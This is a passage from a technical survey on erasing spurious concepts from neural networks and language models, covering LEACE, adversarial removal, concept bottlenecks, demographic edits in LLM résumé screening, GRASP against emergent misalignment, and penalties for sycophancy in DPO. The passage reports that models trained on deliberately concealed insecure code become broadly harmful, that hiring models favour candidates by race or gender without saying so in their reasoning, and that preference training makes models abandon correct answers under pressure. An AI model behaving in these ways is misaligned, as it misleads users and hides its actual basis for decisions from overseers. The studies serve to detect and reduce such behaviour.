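| Waterbird over water | 1 | 0.06 |
| Waterbird over land | 1 | 0.55 |
| Landbird over land | 0 | 0 |
| Landbird over water | 0 | −0.50 |

Before the edit, the readout does not depend on the background. Afterwards, a water background makes it less likely to classify a bird as a waterbird, and the two common kinds of picture are almost indistinguishable. Holstege and colleagues saw this pattern in a real network. After erasure with INLP or LEACE, accuracy was much lower on common pictures, such as landbirds over land, than on rare ones. They designed joint subspace estimation to avoid this problem.

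Erasure can also make a fair readout unfair. Suppose the first number in an activation is +1 for a nurse and −1 for a surgeon, and the second is +1 for a woman and −1 for a man. Half the people are women, and 80% of the women and 20% of the men are nurses. A readout that uses only the first number treats men and women in the same profession alike. The average of that number is 0.6 for women and −0.6 for men, so LEACE subtracts 0.6 for every woman and adds 0.6 for every man. Female nurses then score 0.4 and male nurses 1.6, so a readout with a cut-off at 0.5 would miss every female nurse.

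LEACE gives men and women equal average scores. Of the fairness criteria described earlier, this is closer to equal selection rates than to equal error rates. Equal averages over all the biographies do not guarantee equal averages among nurses, which may be why refitting the profession classifier widened the gap again. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* therefore distinguishes erasure over the whole dataset from a condition that applies separately within each part of the task. It also discusses SPLINCE, a variant that makes the group averages equal while preserving the covariance between the activations and the task label.

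### Training a network against a probe

Adversarial removal trains the network itself to stop encoding the concept. A probe learns to detect the concept while the network learns to make the probe fail. *Deep Concept Removal* (Klochkov, Ton and colleagues, 2023) applies such probes at several layers at once. It trains the probes on a separate set of examples with and without the concept, as in TCAV, so the main training data don't need concept labels.

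Klochkov and colleagues use the squared length of the probe's weights as their penalty. They fit each probe with a term that keeps its weights small, so the best weights are zero if the activations contain nothing useful for detecting the concept. A network could lower the penalty without removing the concept by multiplying its activations by 1,000, since the probe would then need much smaller weights. They prevent this by normalising the activations first.

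They tested which layers to probe by adding stripes to training pictures of handwritten digits. The angle of the stripes revealed the digit, and the test pictures had no stripes. With a probe only at the layer just before the output, two networks reached 98% accuracy, but a third, whose middle layers were much wider than its last one, reached only 84%. Adding a probe at the widest layer raised the third network's accuracy to about 98%.

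In a 14-layer network, probes worked best at layers whose output is much larger than the next layer's. The most successful combinations of layers gave at least 86% accuracy, while one set of three layers gave about 20%. Klochkov and colleagues suggest that when a network compresses its activations, it mixes the concept with other features, so removing the concept later also removes useful information.

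Results on standard benchmarks were mixed. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 79.7% with ordinary training to 83.9%, compared with 86.9% for a method that uses group labels during training. On Waterbirds, it fell from 85.5% to 68.2%. The 85.5% baseline is much higher than Sagawa and colleagues' 60.0%, partly because its developers used labelled groups to choose the training settings. Klochkov and colleagues suspect that simple visual features such as backgrounds are harder to remove because the network relies on them throughout. They also report that training is slow and that their current method does not scale well to larger models.

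### Editing race and gender in hiring decisions

Karvonen and Marks (2025) ran the most detailed test of affine editing on language models, in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They asked models to screen résumés from real applicants in information technology, changing only the details that signalled race or gender. The names indicated whether a candidate was Black or White and male or female. The commercial models included GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the open models were Gemma-2 27B, two sizes of Gemma-3, and Mistral Small 24B.

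Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a short reminder of the law to a detailed statement of fair hiring principles. In simple prompts, the instructions kept differences in interview rates close to zero. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. In some tests, they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

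These additions brought back differences of up to 12 percentage points, averaged over the four instructions. Mistral's racial gap rose from 2 points to 11 when the prompt described Meta. With the same description, the three commercial models had gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. Asking them to explain their reasoning before answering removed the gaps, but adding a demand for high selectivity to the prompt brought them back.

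Every gap favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks thought Meta's language about diversity might be responsible, but removing it left gaps of similar size, and they did not find the cause.

Reading the models' explanations would not have revealed the problem. Keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o found no mention of race or gender in them. Karvonen and Marks also examined the reasoning of Claude 4 Sonnet, which has been trained to reason before answering, on 63 résumés where changing the demographic signal had changed its decision. They found no mention of race or gender in that reasoning either.

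They then edited the open models, whose activations they could access. The edit has four steps, which they carried out at every layer:

1. Average the activations for each group, such as Black and White applicants, using a separate set of artificial decision scenarios.
2. Subtract one average from the other and divide each number in the result by its standard deviation. Scale the resulting direction to length 1.
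3. Find where each group's average lies along this direction, and take the midpoint.
4. While the model is running, move every activation to that midpoint, separately for race and for gender.

Simple projection also worked for Gemma-2 and Mistral in early tests, but it damaged the Gemma-3 models so badly that they could not give valid answers. Dividing by the standard deviation also helped preserve Gemma-3's general abilities. It reduces the influence of numbers that vary widely for reasons unrelated to the concept, much as a probe does.

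After editing, the gaps were usually below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. In prompts where the models had shown little bias to begin with, the edit changed the average acceptance rate by at most 1.8 points. The cost to general ability, measured by the percentage of correct answers on MMLU (a multiple-choice test covering many subjects), varied between models:

| Model | Points lost | Score before editing | Score after editing |
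|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 12B | 3.71 | 73.19 | 69.48 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 1.11 | 77.29 | 76.18 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.48 | 75.67 | 75.19 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.10 | 79.92 | 79.82 |

The edit also worked when the résumé contained no name. Karvonen and Marks added membership of the alumni network of either a historically Black college, such as Howard, or a mostly White one, such as Georgetown. The models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges, and editing the activations greatly reduced the difference. A college can also signal other things, such as prestige, but the edit was built from separate data about race, so it probably would not have helped if race had played no part.

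This is good evidence that the edit works, because the directions came from data other than the test résumés. But the study covers only Black and White candidates and only men and women, so it doesn't show whether the edit works for age, disability or other racial groups. The prompts also typically lacked the detailed job descriptions that a real employer would use.

### Whether the edit works with other prompts

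In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) had less success moving an edit from one setting to another. They studied two smaller models, Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B, which decided whether to admit students or hire applicants. Names suggested whether each person was Asian, Black, Latino or White. Gemma admitted 62% of White applicants and about 50% of equally qualified Black applicants.

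Their bias score is the standard deviation of a model's decisions for four people with the same qualifications but different races, averaged over many profiles and multiplied by 100. The score is 0 if the model always treats all four alike and 50, the maximum, if it always accepts two and rejects two.

Nguyen and Tan looked for a set of directions that controls the effect of race on the decision. They replaced one applicant's position along candidate directions with another's, and adjusted the directions until the model answered as if it had received the other applicant's name. For Gemma, they used 500 dimensions out of 2,048. On new examples, this replacement gave the intended answer up to 85% of the time.

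They then either averaged the applicants' positions along these dimensions or projected the dimensions out. The first four rows below use directions fitted to the same task, and the last three apply directions from the admissions task to a new setting.

| Gemma's task | Edit | Bias score | Change in acceptance rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions | Averaging | 13.54 → 5.75 | +5.0 |
| Admissions | Projection | 13.54 → 2.60 | +7.6 |
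| Hiring | Averaging | 8.55 → 5.31 | +2.3 |
| Hiring | Projection | 8.55 → 0.00 | −64.4 |
| Hiring, using admissions directions | Averaging | 7.28 → 2.67 | +4.3 |
| Admissions, profile as a bulleted list | Averaging | 9.50 → 3.11 | −37.2 |
| Admissions, race stated openly | Averaging | 22.32 → 4.83 | +20.5 |

The perfect score in the fourth row is meaningless because the edited model rejected every applicant. Projecting out 500 random dimensions had the same effect. The bulleted list caused a similar failure, cutting the acceptance rate from 41% to 4%. When the profile stated the applicant's race, averaging the entire activation reduced bias about as well as averaging only the race dimensions, so the race directions added little. The directions from the admissions task did work for hiring. The results for LLaMA were weaker.

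Prompting was no better. Telling Gemma not to discriminate raised its bias score for hiring from 8.55 to 20.34, and several other instructions made it reject everyone.

The two studies differ in too many ways to show why one edit carried over to new prompts and the other did not. Karvonen and Marks used larger models and edited one direction for each attribute, at every layer and every word. Nguyen and Tan edited hundreds of dimensions at one layer, and only at the last word of the prompt. Anyone using either method should test it on the exact prompt format they plan to use, and check acceptance rates as well as bias.

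### When the model needs the concept

Grammar is an extreme example of a concept that a model needs. Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to remove part-of-speech information from every layer of several language models, starting with the first layer because an edit at one layer changes the activations in later ones. For LLaMA 7B, prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing random directions left it at 0.69. Pythia 12B's error rose from 0.62 to 3.20, worse than the 2.66 from guessing by word frequencies alone.

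A model can need a sensitive concept to do its job. A hiring assistant should not prefer women or men, but it may need to use the right pronouns when it writes to a candidate. A model also has to recognise harmful requests in order to refuse them. In such cases, engineers need to stop a particular use of the concept without deleting the concept.

Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, try to remove a concept from the representation while a language model is learning a new task. Their main example is a set of programming answers containing security flaws, written by a language model that was told to conceal the flaws. Training another model on these answers can make it give harmful replies on unrelated subjects, a problem known as emergent misalignment. Earlier researchers found that the problem did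 not appear when the same kind of code came with an educational purpose. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues argue that the model learns the malicious attitude along with the coding task because the two always occur together in the data.

Their method, GRASP, looks for that attitude in the changes that training makes to the model's weights. They use LoRA, a common technique that learns a small addition to each weight matrix. Such an addition is a sum of simple patterns, each of which responds to one direction in the input and writes along one direction in the output. GRASP treats the largest pattern as the unwanted factor. This requires three assumptions:

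- The unwanted factor pushes the weights in the same direction for every training example.
- The task is complex, so its effect is spread over many patterns.
- The link between the factor and the task surprises the original model, so the factor produces much larger weight changes than the task does.

Let a be the average strength of the unwanted factor's push on the weights, m the strength of the task's, and r the number of patterns over which the task is spread. With enough training examples, the match between the largest pattern and the unwanted factor is at least

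1 − 2m ÷ (a√r)

where 1 is a perfect match. If the factor's push is ten times as strong as the task's and r is 25, the match is at least 0.96. If the two are equally strong and r is 4, the formula gives 0, so it guarantees nothing.

GRASP first trains the model normally and records the largest pattern in each weight matrix. It then discards that training and starts again, projecting the pattern out of every update. If the pattern occupies the top-left entry of a two-by-two matrix, an update with rows (3, 1) and (2, 4) becomes one with rows (0, 1) and (2, 4). This is the same operation that turns (3, 4) into (0, 4), applied to changes in the weights. Anything the original model had already learned along that pattern remains.

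Gilligan-Lee and colleagues tested this on a coding model with 32 billion parameters. They asked it eight general questions 100 times each and had a language model judge the replies. The last column measures how often it wrote insecure code, the task it was trained to do:

| Training method | Harmful replies, excluding incoherent ones | Harmful replies, all | Insecure code on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
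| Ordinary | 4.0% | 59.1% | 93.9% |
| Concept ablation, first version | 0.5% | not reported | 84.8% |
| Concept ablation, second version | 2.4% | not reported | 87.3% |
| Labelled direction, one pass | 0.6% | 1.0% | 78.8% |
| Labelled direction, two passes | 3.3% | 9.8% | 93.6% |
| GRASP, two passes | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.2% |
| GRASP, three passes | 0.0% | 0.0% | 92.3% |

Concept ablation removes labelled directions from the activations during training. The "labelled direction" rows show the results of projecting a difference of means out of the weight updates. This worked at first, but the harmful replies returned in the second pass, when the model apparently learned the attitude along other directions. They did not return with GRASP. Its result of zero is impressive but comes from only eight questions.

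The second test trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 7,049 conversations containing subtly bad medical advice. GRASP reduced harmful replies to 800 general questions from 2.7% to 0.5%. On medical questions, the model scored 2.28 out of 5 for following the style of the training data, the same as after ordinary training. Projecting the direction out of the activations while the model was in use reduced harmful replies to 0.3%, but the style score on medical questions fell to 1.18 and the model refused 65 of the 800 general questions.

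The third test used financial advice from Reddit, with 70% of the documents leaning to the political right and the rest neutral. Ordinary training raised the probability of a right-leaning reply on other political topics from 0.336 to 0.473, while training with GRASP raised it to 0.397. A language model also rated the substance of the financial advice from 0 to 5. Both kinds of training lowered this score, from 1.69 for the original model to 0.99 with GRASP and 0.77 with ordinary training.

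Gilligan-Lee and colleagues chose datasets where they expected their assumptions to hold. On a simpler task, the largest pattern might be the one the model is meant to learn, and GRASP would then block it. The researchers suggest inspecting the pattern before removing it, so the method still depends on someone's judgement about what is spurious. GRASP also blocks only what new training adds, so if a model already favours some applicants before fine-tuning, as the hiring models did, that preference remains.

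## Using named concepts to change the training data or the model's structure

Penalties and erasure both act on a model's activations, so they depend on an accurate concept direction. Engineers can also change the training pictures so that the shortcut no longer predicts the label, or build a model that must base its decision on scores for a list of named concepts. People can inspect the new pictures and the list directly, but a concept's score often contains more information than its name suggests.

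### Blending concept images into other classes

*Discover and Cure* (Wu, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) introduces DISC, a method that looks for probable shortcuts and adds them to the classes that lack them. If most of the cats in a dataset are on beds, DISC blends pictures of beds into pictures of dogs, so that a bed no longer indicates a cat.

The method needs a bank of concepts to choose from. Wu and colleagues used 224, including "bed", "bamboo" and "stripes". For each one, they generated 200 pictures with the image generator Stable Diffusion and fitted a concept direction with a support vector machine. DISC then works as follows:

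1. Divide each class into clusters, using the activations and predictions of a model with ordinary training. Combine one cluster from each class into an "environment", such as indoor cats with outdoor dogs.
2. For each environment, calculate how its examples alone would change the readout's weights, and how far that change lies along each concept direction.
3. Calculate the variance of these values across environments. A cat's shape should matter about equally in all of them, while beds matter much more in some than in others.
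4. Blend images of the high-variance concepts into pictures of the other classes. A blend of 70% dog and 30% bed keeps the label "dog".
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 in every epoch.

Suppose the values for "bed" in three environments are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2, and those for "ears" are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6. The variances are about 0.127 and 0.007. DISC samples concepts in proportion to their variance, so if these were the only two concepts linked to cats, it would choose "bed" 95% of the time.

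Wu and colleagues report that DISC beat the best earlier methods by 7.5 and 9.6 percentage points on two tasks. The first task, from the MetaShift collection, is to tell cats from dogs when the training pictures show cats on sofas or beds and dogs with benches or bikes. On this task, worst-group accuracy was 73.5% with DISC, 66.0% with the best earlier method and 62.1% with ordinary training.

The second task is to separate melanomas from benign lesions in ISIC images. DISC raised the AUROC from 0.455 to 0.551, which is only slightly better than guessing (0.5). All the earlier methods scored below 0.5, probably because the training sets exaggerated seven shortcuts that then misled the models on the test images.

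DISC reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.7% on Waterbirds, compared with 90.6% for Group DRO, Sagawa and colleagues' method of concentrating training on the worst-performing group. In this test, DISC also gave extra weight to the rare groups, which requires group labels.

The bank does not have to contain the exact shortcut. It had no "ruler" concept, but "stripes", which resemble a ruler's markings, ranked among the top three concepts for the skin images. When Wu and colleagues removed "sofa" and "bed" from the bank, DISC selected "fireplace", "bedrooms" and "paisley" for cats, and worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.2 points. Updating the ranking during training mattered more. With a fixed ranking, the model relied less on the top concepts but could rely more on others, and on two of the four datasets the results were worse than with randomly chosen concept images.

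In the comparisons described earlier, directions from support vector machines aligned poorly with the change a concept causes. This matters less for DISC, which uses the directions only to choose pictures. But DISC cannot help if every cat in the data is on a bed, because nothing would then distinguish the bed from the cat.

### Asking a teacher to label altered pictures

Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation creates the missing combinations by altering existing pictures. *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (2023) introduced the method, and *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) developed it further. The method needs a trained classifier, a program that generates counterfactuals (pictures altered so that the classifier changes its prediction) and a teacher, who may be a person.

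For example, suppose a classifier correctly labels a waterbird over water. The program alters the picture until the classifier's answer becomes "landbird". The teacher compares the two pictures and decides what has changed:

- If the bird now looks like a landbird, the alteration changed a sound reason for the answer. The new picture receives the label "landbird".
- If the bird is the same and only the water has turned into forest, the alteration changed a shortcut. The new picture keeps the label "waterbird".

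Either way, the picture goes into the training set. In the second case, it shows a waterbird over land, a combination the set may not have contained before. The classifier then trains on the larger set, and the process repeats.

Nobody has to name the shortcut in advance, because the program alters whatever the classifier responds to. The teacher also supplies the information that DISC lacks when the bed and the cat always appear together. But the program must be able to alter the shortcut convincingly, or the teacher will never see it. Teachers' mistakes have much the same effect as wrong labels in ordinary training. Delzer and Bender found this method the most consistently effective of those they compared, though Bender helped develop it.

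### Deciding through a layer of named concepts

A concept bottleneck model turns an input into scores for named concepts and then predicts the class from those scores alone. A model that grades arthritis from knee X-rays, for instance, might first score bone spurs and the space in the joint. The second stage is usually linear, so each concept has a visible weight for each class.

This makes some corrections very simple. Suppose a bird classifier has two concepts, each scored +1 if present and −1 if absent, and calculates

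waterbird score = webbed feet + 2 × water

A waterbird over land scores 1 − 2 = −1, so the model classifies it as a landbird. Setting the weight on water to zero raises the bird's score to 1, and the model then classifies it correctly. The engineer doesn't have to estimate a direction or retrain anything.

Early concept bottleneck models needed people to label every concept in every training picture. Many newer ones use CLIP, which scores how closely a picture matches a phrase such as "webbed feet". CLIP tends to give related phrases similar scores, so *CHOQOLATE* (Kazmierczak, Cohen and Clausel, 2026) merges related concepts into a few combined scores. Each combined score has weights on single concepts and on pairs, where a pair contributes either the smaller or the larger of its two scores. Deleting a concept means removing its own weight and every pair that includes it, then rescaling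 the remaining weights to add up to 1.

Suppose one combined score has a weight of 0.4 on "beak", 0.2 on "feathers", 0.2 on "lake" and 0.2 on the smaller of "beak" and "lake". Deleting "lake" removes the last two terms. The remaining weights, 0.4 and 0.2, are rescaled to about 0.67 and 0.33.

Kazmierczak and colleagues tested this by deleting background concepts for Waterbirds and gender concepts for CelebA after training:

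| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| All concepts | 46.5% | 23.9% |
| Spurious concepts left out before training | 60.3% | 32.2% |
| Spurious concepts deleted after training | 68.3% | 37.8% |
| Group DRO | 67.3% | 47.2% |

Average accuracy also rose, by about 5 points on Waterbirds and 3 on CelebA. Deleting the concepts after training scored higher than leaving them out from the start, but its results varied by about 10 points on Waterbirds and 12 on CelebA, so that advantage is uncertain. The corrected CelebA model still misclassified most of the group it did worst on. The researchers also knew which concepts were spurious because the datasets define them.

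### When the list of concepts is incomplete

A bottleneck loses accuracy if its list of concepts omits a useful one. Wang, Jabbour and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Concept Credible Models for Mitigating Shortcuts*, give the example of an unusually shaped windpipe, which helped a model recognise flare-ups of a chronic lung disease but which most clinicians would leave out if asked to list the relevant signs. Their method lets the model learn such unlisted concepts while discouraging it from learning shortcuts.

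Suppose the severity of a disease is C + U, where C is a known sign and U is one that nobody has listed. Suppose also that S, the type of scanner, equals C throughout the training data. An ordinary linear model might learn 0.5C + 0.5S + U, which predicts severity perfectly until the hospital changes its scanners. A bottleneck that uses only C does not depend on the scanner, but it also leaves out U.

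The first approach, CCM RES, trains a bottleneck on the known concepts, then trains a second model on the whole input to predict the remaining error. If U is unrelated to C and S, the bottleneck learns C and the remaining error is U. The scanner does not help to predict U, so training should not lead the second model to use it.

This approach fails when the shortcut is correlated with the unlisted concept. Suppose C, S and U each have mean 0 and variance 1, and U has a correlation of 0.5 with both C and S. The bottleneck now learns 1.5C, because C also predicts part of U. The remaining error is U − 0.5C, which the second model can reproduce on the training data as U − 0.5S. The combined prediction, 1.5C + U − 0.5S, becomes wrong when the scanner changes.

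The second approach, CCM EYE, trains the two parts together with a penalty on their weights:

penalty = A + √(A² + B²)

Here A is the sum of the absolute weights on everything outside the list, and B is the length of the vector of weights on the known concepts. A single weight of 1 gives a penalty of 1 if it is on a known concept and 2 if it is on anything else. In the example, the penalty is about 2.41 for the correct solution, C + U, and about 3.08 for 0.5C + 0.5S + U. Wang and colleagues make the penalty as strong as they can without significantly reducing accuracy on held-out data from the biased source. The model therefore keeps U, which it needs for accuracy, and drops S, which adds nothing once the model has C.

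They tested both approaches on photographs of 200 bird species. They added visual noise to the training pictures, in amounts that depended on the birds' listed attributes, so the noise level became a shortcut to the species. The table gives accuracy with this pattern of noise and without it:

| Model | With the shortcut | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 75.7% | 55.8% |
| Known concepts only | 71.6% | 72.8% |
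| Concepts and picture, no penalty | 76.0% | 69.7% |
| CCM RES | 75.6% | 76.0% |
| CCM EYE | 76.0% | 75.2% |

The chest X-ray task was to detect fluid in the lungs, with the patient's sex as the shortcut. CCM EYE outperformed the alternatives on a range of test sets, but every method did much worse when the link between sex and disease was reversed. The "concepts" in this test were 2,048 activations from a network trained to detect enlarged hearts, so the result provides little evidence about named concepts. Wang and colleagues also warn that the model can still learn a shortcut that contains information the known concepts lack, so someone has to check what the model has learned beyond those concepts.

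### How concept scores leak information

All these designs assume that a score for "webbed feet" contains information only about webbed feet. Often it also contains information about the background or the person in the picture, which is called leakage. Even if the leakage in each score is tiny, it can add up across many scores. Suppose each of 400 concept scores is 0.01 higher on average in pictures of women, while other influences give it a standard deviation of 0.1. A single score identifies the person's gender only 52% of the time. If those other influences are independent, the average of all 400 scores has a standard deviation of 0.005 and identifies gender 84% of the time.

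Because of leakage, deleting a concept from a bottleneck doesn't guarantee that the model stops using it. An engineer can delete every concept that mentions gender, but the readout can still recover gender from the remaining scores. The engineer can't see this by inspecting the weights, because the remaining concepts all have names that seem unrelated to gender.

Kim, Wang and Qiu (2024), in *Constructing Concept-based Models to Mitigate Spurious Correlations with Minimal Human Effort*, measured how much background information leaks into concept scores on Waterbirds. They used 112 concepts that describe only the birds' appearance, then trained a classifier to predict the background from the concept scores. The classifier was right 72.8% of the time with scores from CLIP and 53.0% with scores from a model trained on people's yes-or-no labels, where guessing would give 50%. The CLIP bottleneck's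 worst-group accuracy at recognising birds was only 31.6%, compared with 85.0% for the bottleneck trained on human labels.

They suggest two causes. CLIP may have learned from its own training pictures that waterbirds' features appear near water, and graded scores have more room for extra information than yes-or-no ones. However, Sinha and Zhang (2025) report in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* that yes-or-no concepts leak more. The Waterbirds test cannot settle this because it changed both the source and the form of the scores. Sinha and Zhang also report that deliberately altering an input can disturb the concept scores.

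### Replacing human labels with a model's answers

Human labels leaked little in that test, but they are expensive. Kim, Wang and Qiu therefore use language models to build a bottleneck with yes-or-no concepts:

1. GPT-3 lists visual concepts that might distinguish the classes.
2. LLaVA, a language model that can read images, describes each training picture in a sentence. GPT-3 extracts keywords from the descriptions, and the researchers calculate how strongly each keyword correlates with the class.
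3. They remove concepts that resemble the strongly correlated keywords, since these may be shortcuts.
4. LLaVA answers a yes-or-no question about each remaining concept in each picture. The answers serve as training labels for the bottleneck.

An optional step corrects common errors. LLaVA often described metal can openers as wooden when they lay on a wooden table, so for some concepts the researchers removed the background before asking LLaVA about them. The share of can openers labelled as wooden then fell from 21% to 3%.

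The method's worst-group accuracy on MetaShift was 78.0%, compared with 73.5% for DISC. In telling can openers from letter openers, it was 90.0%, compared with 80.0% without the background correction and 68.0% for ordinary training. On Waterbirds, it was 83.2%, close to the 85.0% with human labels but below Group DRO's 91.4%.

These results are surprisingly good given the poor quality of the labels. On Waterbirds, only 21% of LLaVA's "yes" answers, on average, matched the human labels, which also contain errors. The filter in step 3 is crude too, because a keyword can correlate with a class for a legitimate reason. For the openers, it flagged "opener" as well as "can", the known shortcut. The method also still used some group labels, because the researchers decided when to stop training based on worst-group accuracy on validation pictures.

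### Gender in pictures of everyday activities

*Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification* (Tong, Salaun and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a bottleneck makes a classifier fairer. It uses 20,792 pictures from ImSitu, a dataset of people doing things such as frying or pedalling. The classifier has to recognise which of 200 activities each picture shows. Men appear in 51.9% of the pictures, but one gender usually dominates each activity, with an average share of 61.5%. GPT-3 supplied the concepts, nearly 2,000 before the final filter, and CLIP scored them.

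Tong and colleagues measure bias using leakage, which here means how well somebody could guess a person's gender from an activity label without seeing the picture. Dataset leakage uses the true labels, and model leakage uses the labels the model predicts. A model's mistakes also affect how well gender can be guessed from its labels, so the researchers first add random errors to the true labels until they are only as accurate as the model's. Bias amplification is model leakage minus the dataset leakage measured with these altered labels. If gender can be guessed 63% of the time from the model's labels and 55% of the time from the altered true labels, bias amplification is 8 percentage points.

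They compared a black-box network, a bottleneck with few non-zero weights, and a bottleneck that sets all but the highest concept scores for each picture to zero. They also tried adversarial training against a model that predicts gender from the classifier's output.

| Model | Accuracy | Bias amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Black box | 44.10% | 8.68% |
| Black box, adversarial training | 42.83% | 7.21% |
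| Few weights | 41.51% | 8.19% |
| Few weights, adversarial training | 40.06% | 6.87% |
| Highest scores only | 43.35% | 7.84% |
| Highest scores only, adversarial training | 42.69% | 6.29% |

The best combination, a bottleneck with the score filter and adversarial training, reduced bias amplification by 2.4 points (28%) relative to the black box and lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. The bottleneck with the filter accounts for about 0.8 points of the reduction. Adversarial training accounts for the other 1.6, and it helped the black box almost as much. The filter's advantage is that it needs no gender labels.

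Deleting concepts worked poorly. To find biased ones, the researchers trained the bottleneck to predict gender and looked at the concepts with the largest weights. These included "a necktie" and "a blouse", but also "clay" and "a mat". When they removed biased concepts and retrained the model, fairness did not improve. They suspect that the new readout recovered gender from the remaining concepts. Deleting 50 concepts without retraining lowered bias amplification by 0.5 points and accuracy by about 0.6 points. In Kazmierczak and colleagues' tests, deleting concepts after training also worked at least as well as leaving them out beforehand, perhaps for the same reason.

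Leakage also makes the model's explanations less useful. For one picture of frying, 332 concepts contributed to the prediction. The largest contributions came from sensible concepts such as "a stove" and "a kitchen", but the 307 smallest together mattered about as much as the eight largest. When Tong and colleagues kept only the 25 largest, the prediction changed from "frying" to "cooking".

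## Concept signals in language-model training: sycophancy, reward hacking and harmful answers

A language model writes whole replies instead of choosing from a short list of classes, so its developers rely heavily on comparisons and rewards to train it. Engineers can add concept scores to both kinds of training.

Preference training uses pairs of replies to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected. It adjusts the model to make the chosen reply more probable relative to the rejected one.

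In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies or attempts a task, and a program or another model gives each attempt a reward. Training then makes the kinds of attempt that received high rewards more likely.

### Where the concept score enters

Direct preference optimization (DPO), a widely used form of preference training, calculates a margin for each pair:

margin = β × (change in the chosen reply's log-probability − change in the rejected reply's log-probability)

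Both changes are relative to the model before preference training, and β is a constant. If β is 0.1, and training has raised the chosen reply's log-probability by 2 and lowered the rejected reply's by 3, the margin is 0.5. Training optimizes for a larger margin.

Because the margin is a single number, it can replace the class score in a reliance penalty. If a small step along a "giving in to the user" direction would raise the margin, the model is learning to prefer replies partly because they give in. Penalizing that effect discourages the dependence while still letting the model learn from the other differences between the two replies.

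In reinforcement learning, engineers can instead subtract a concept cost from the reward:

r′ = R − λ Σ_t γ^(t−1) c_t

Here R is the ordinary reward for an attempt, and c_t is the penalty at token t (a token is a word or part of a word), which rises with the strength of the concept in the activations at that token. The discount γ, which is at most 1, makes later tokens count for less. If three tokens have penalties of 0, 1 and 0.5, γ is 0.9 and λ is 0.4, the total deduction is 0.4 × (0 + 0.9 + 0.405), or about 0.52. The deduction limits expression rather than reliance, because it depends on how strongly the concept appears in the attempt and not on why the model produced it.

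Training can lower the penalty in two ways. Suppose a model answers 80% of certain prompts with a harmful reply, which has a penalty of 3, and the rest with a harmless reply, which has no penalty. The average penalty is 2.4. Training could reduce this to 0.6 by making the harmful reply appear only 20% of the time. It could also reach 0.6 by leaving the replies unchanged and changing the activations, so that the same harmful words have a penalty of only 0.75.

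If gradients pass through the score, training can do both, because the gradient includes each weight's effect on the score of a given text. If engineers block those gradients, the penalty is a fixed number for each finished attempt, and the update only changes how probable each attempt is. The activations can still drift as the weights change. Engineers can keep this drift from affecting the score by calculating it from the text with a frozen copy of the model or a different model.

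### Sycophancy that no single example shows

In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) traced how OLMo 3 becomes sycophantic. They took 1,000 multiple-choice questions that the model answered correctly, challenged its answers in 11 different ways, and counted how often it switched to a wrong one. The 7-billion-parameter version did so 12% of the time before DPO and 32% afterwards.

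Much of the increase came from which models wrote the training replies. In nearly half of the pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen reply and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. The larger model's replies are generally better, but it is 22.5 times as sycophantic. Training on these pairs alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%. When Blank and colleagues swapped the labels, so that training favoured the smaller model's replies, the rate was 0.6%.

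They also trained OLMo 3 on replies from 15 different pairs of models. The logarithm of the ratio of the two models' sycophancy rates accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in the result. Ordinary training on the chosen replies alone produced less than half the increase that DPO did, while six other methods that contrast good and bad replies produced at least as large an increase as DPO. The model was therefore learning mainly from the difference between the two sets of replies.

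That difference is almost impossible to see in individual pairs. Only 4% of the examples have more than one turn, and a text search found just 11 in which the user corrects a fact. The model doesn't abandon a correct answer in any of them. Such a weak signal can still affect training. Suppose, for example, that some feature of the writing averages 0.02 standard deviations higher in chosen replies than in rejected ones. The chosen reply would score higher on that feature in only 50.6% of pairs, but over 125,000 pairs the average difference would be about five standard errors from zero.

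This explains why filtering did little to reduce sycophancy. Blank and colleagues removed up to 60,000 pairs that a probe linked to sycophancy and saw little effect, although the same technique works for other behaviors. When Fel and colleagues had a language model judge the replies, it marked fewer than 1% as sycophantic, and more of these were rejected than chosen. They also used their concept direction to remove 30,000 pairs, which lowered sycophancy only slightly.

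They then kept all the data and penalised the margin's reliance on sycophancy, using a direction like the one from their audit. With the gradient × input penalty, sycophancy stayed close to its level before DPO, and the model kept nearly all of DPO's gains on six benchmarks of general ability.

Lowering the learning rate also limits sycophancy, but it loses those gains. Filtering the data, subtracting a concept penalty from each reply's reward, and inoculation prompting had much the same tradeoff. Inoculation prompting adds a request for the unwanted behavior to the training prompts, so that the model is less likely to adopt it in general.

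The noise and shuffle penalties also failed, even though all the penalties had performed similarly on frozen image activations. Fel and colleagues suspect that these two need some examples of the behavior in the data, while gradient × input can steer the weight updates away from sycophancy without such examples. If so, a penalty that works for a classifier may not work in preference training.

The gradient × input penalty also worked on the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 and the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3, with similar values of λ. The result for the largest model is less certain because DPO had increased its sycophancy less, so there was less to correct.

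The test measures only whether the model keeps an initially correct answer when a user challenges it, and not other kinds of sycophancy such as flattery. A model that never changed its answers would get a perfect score, even if it also rejected valid corrections. Showing that the penalty improved the model's judgement would require a second test in which users correct the model's wrong answers.

### Adding the trait during training

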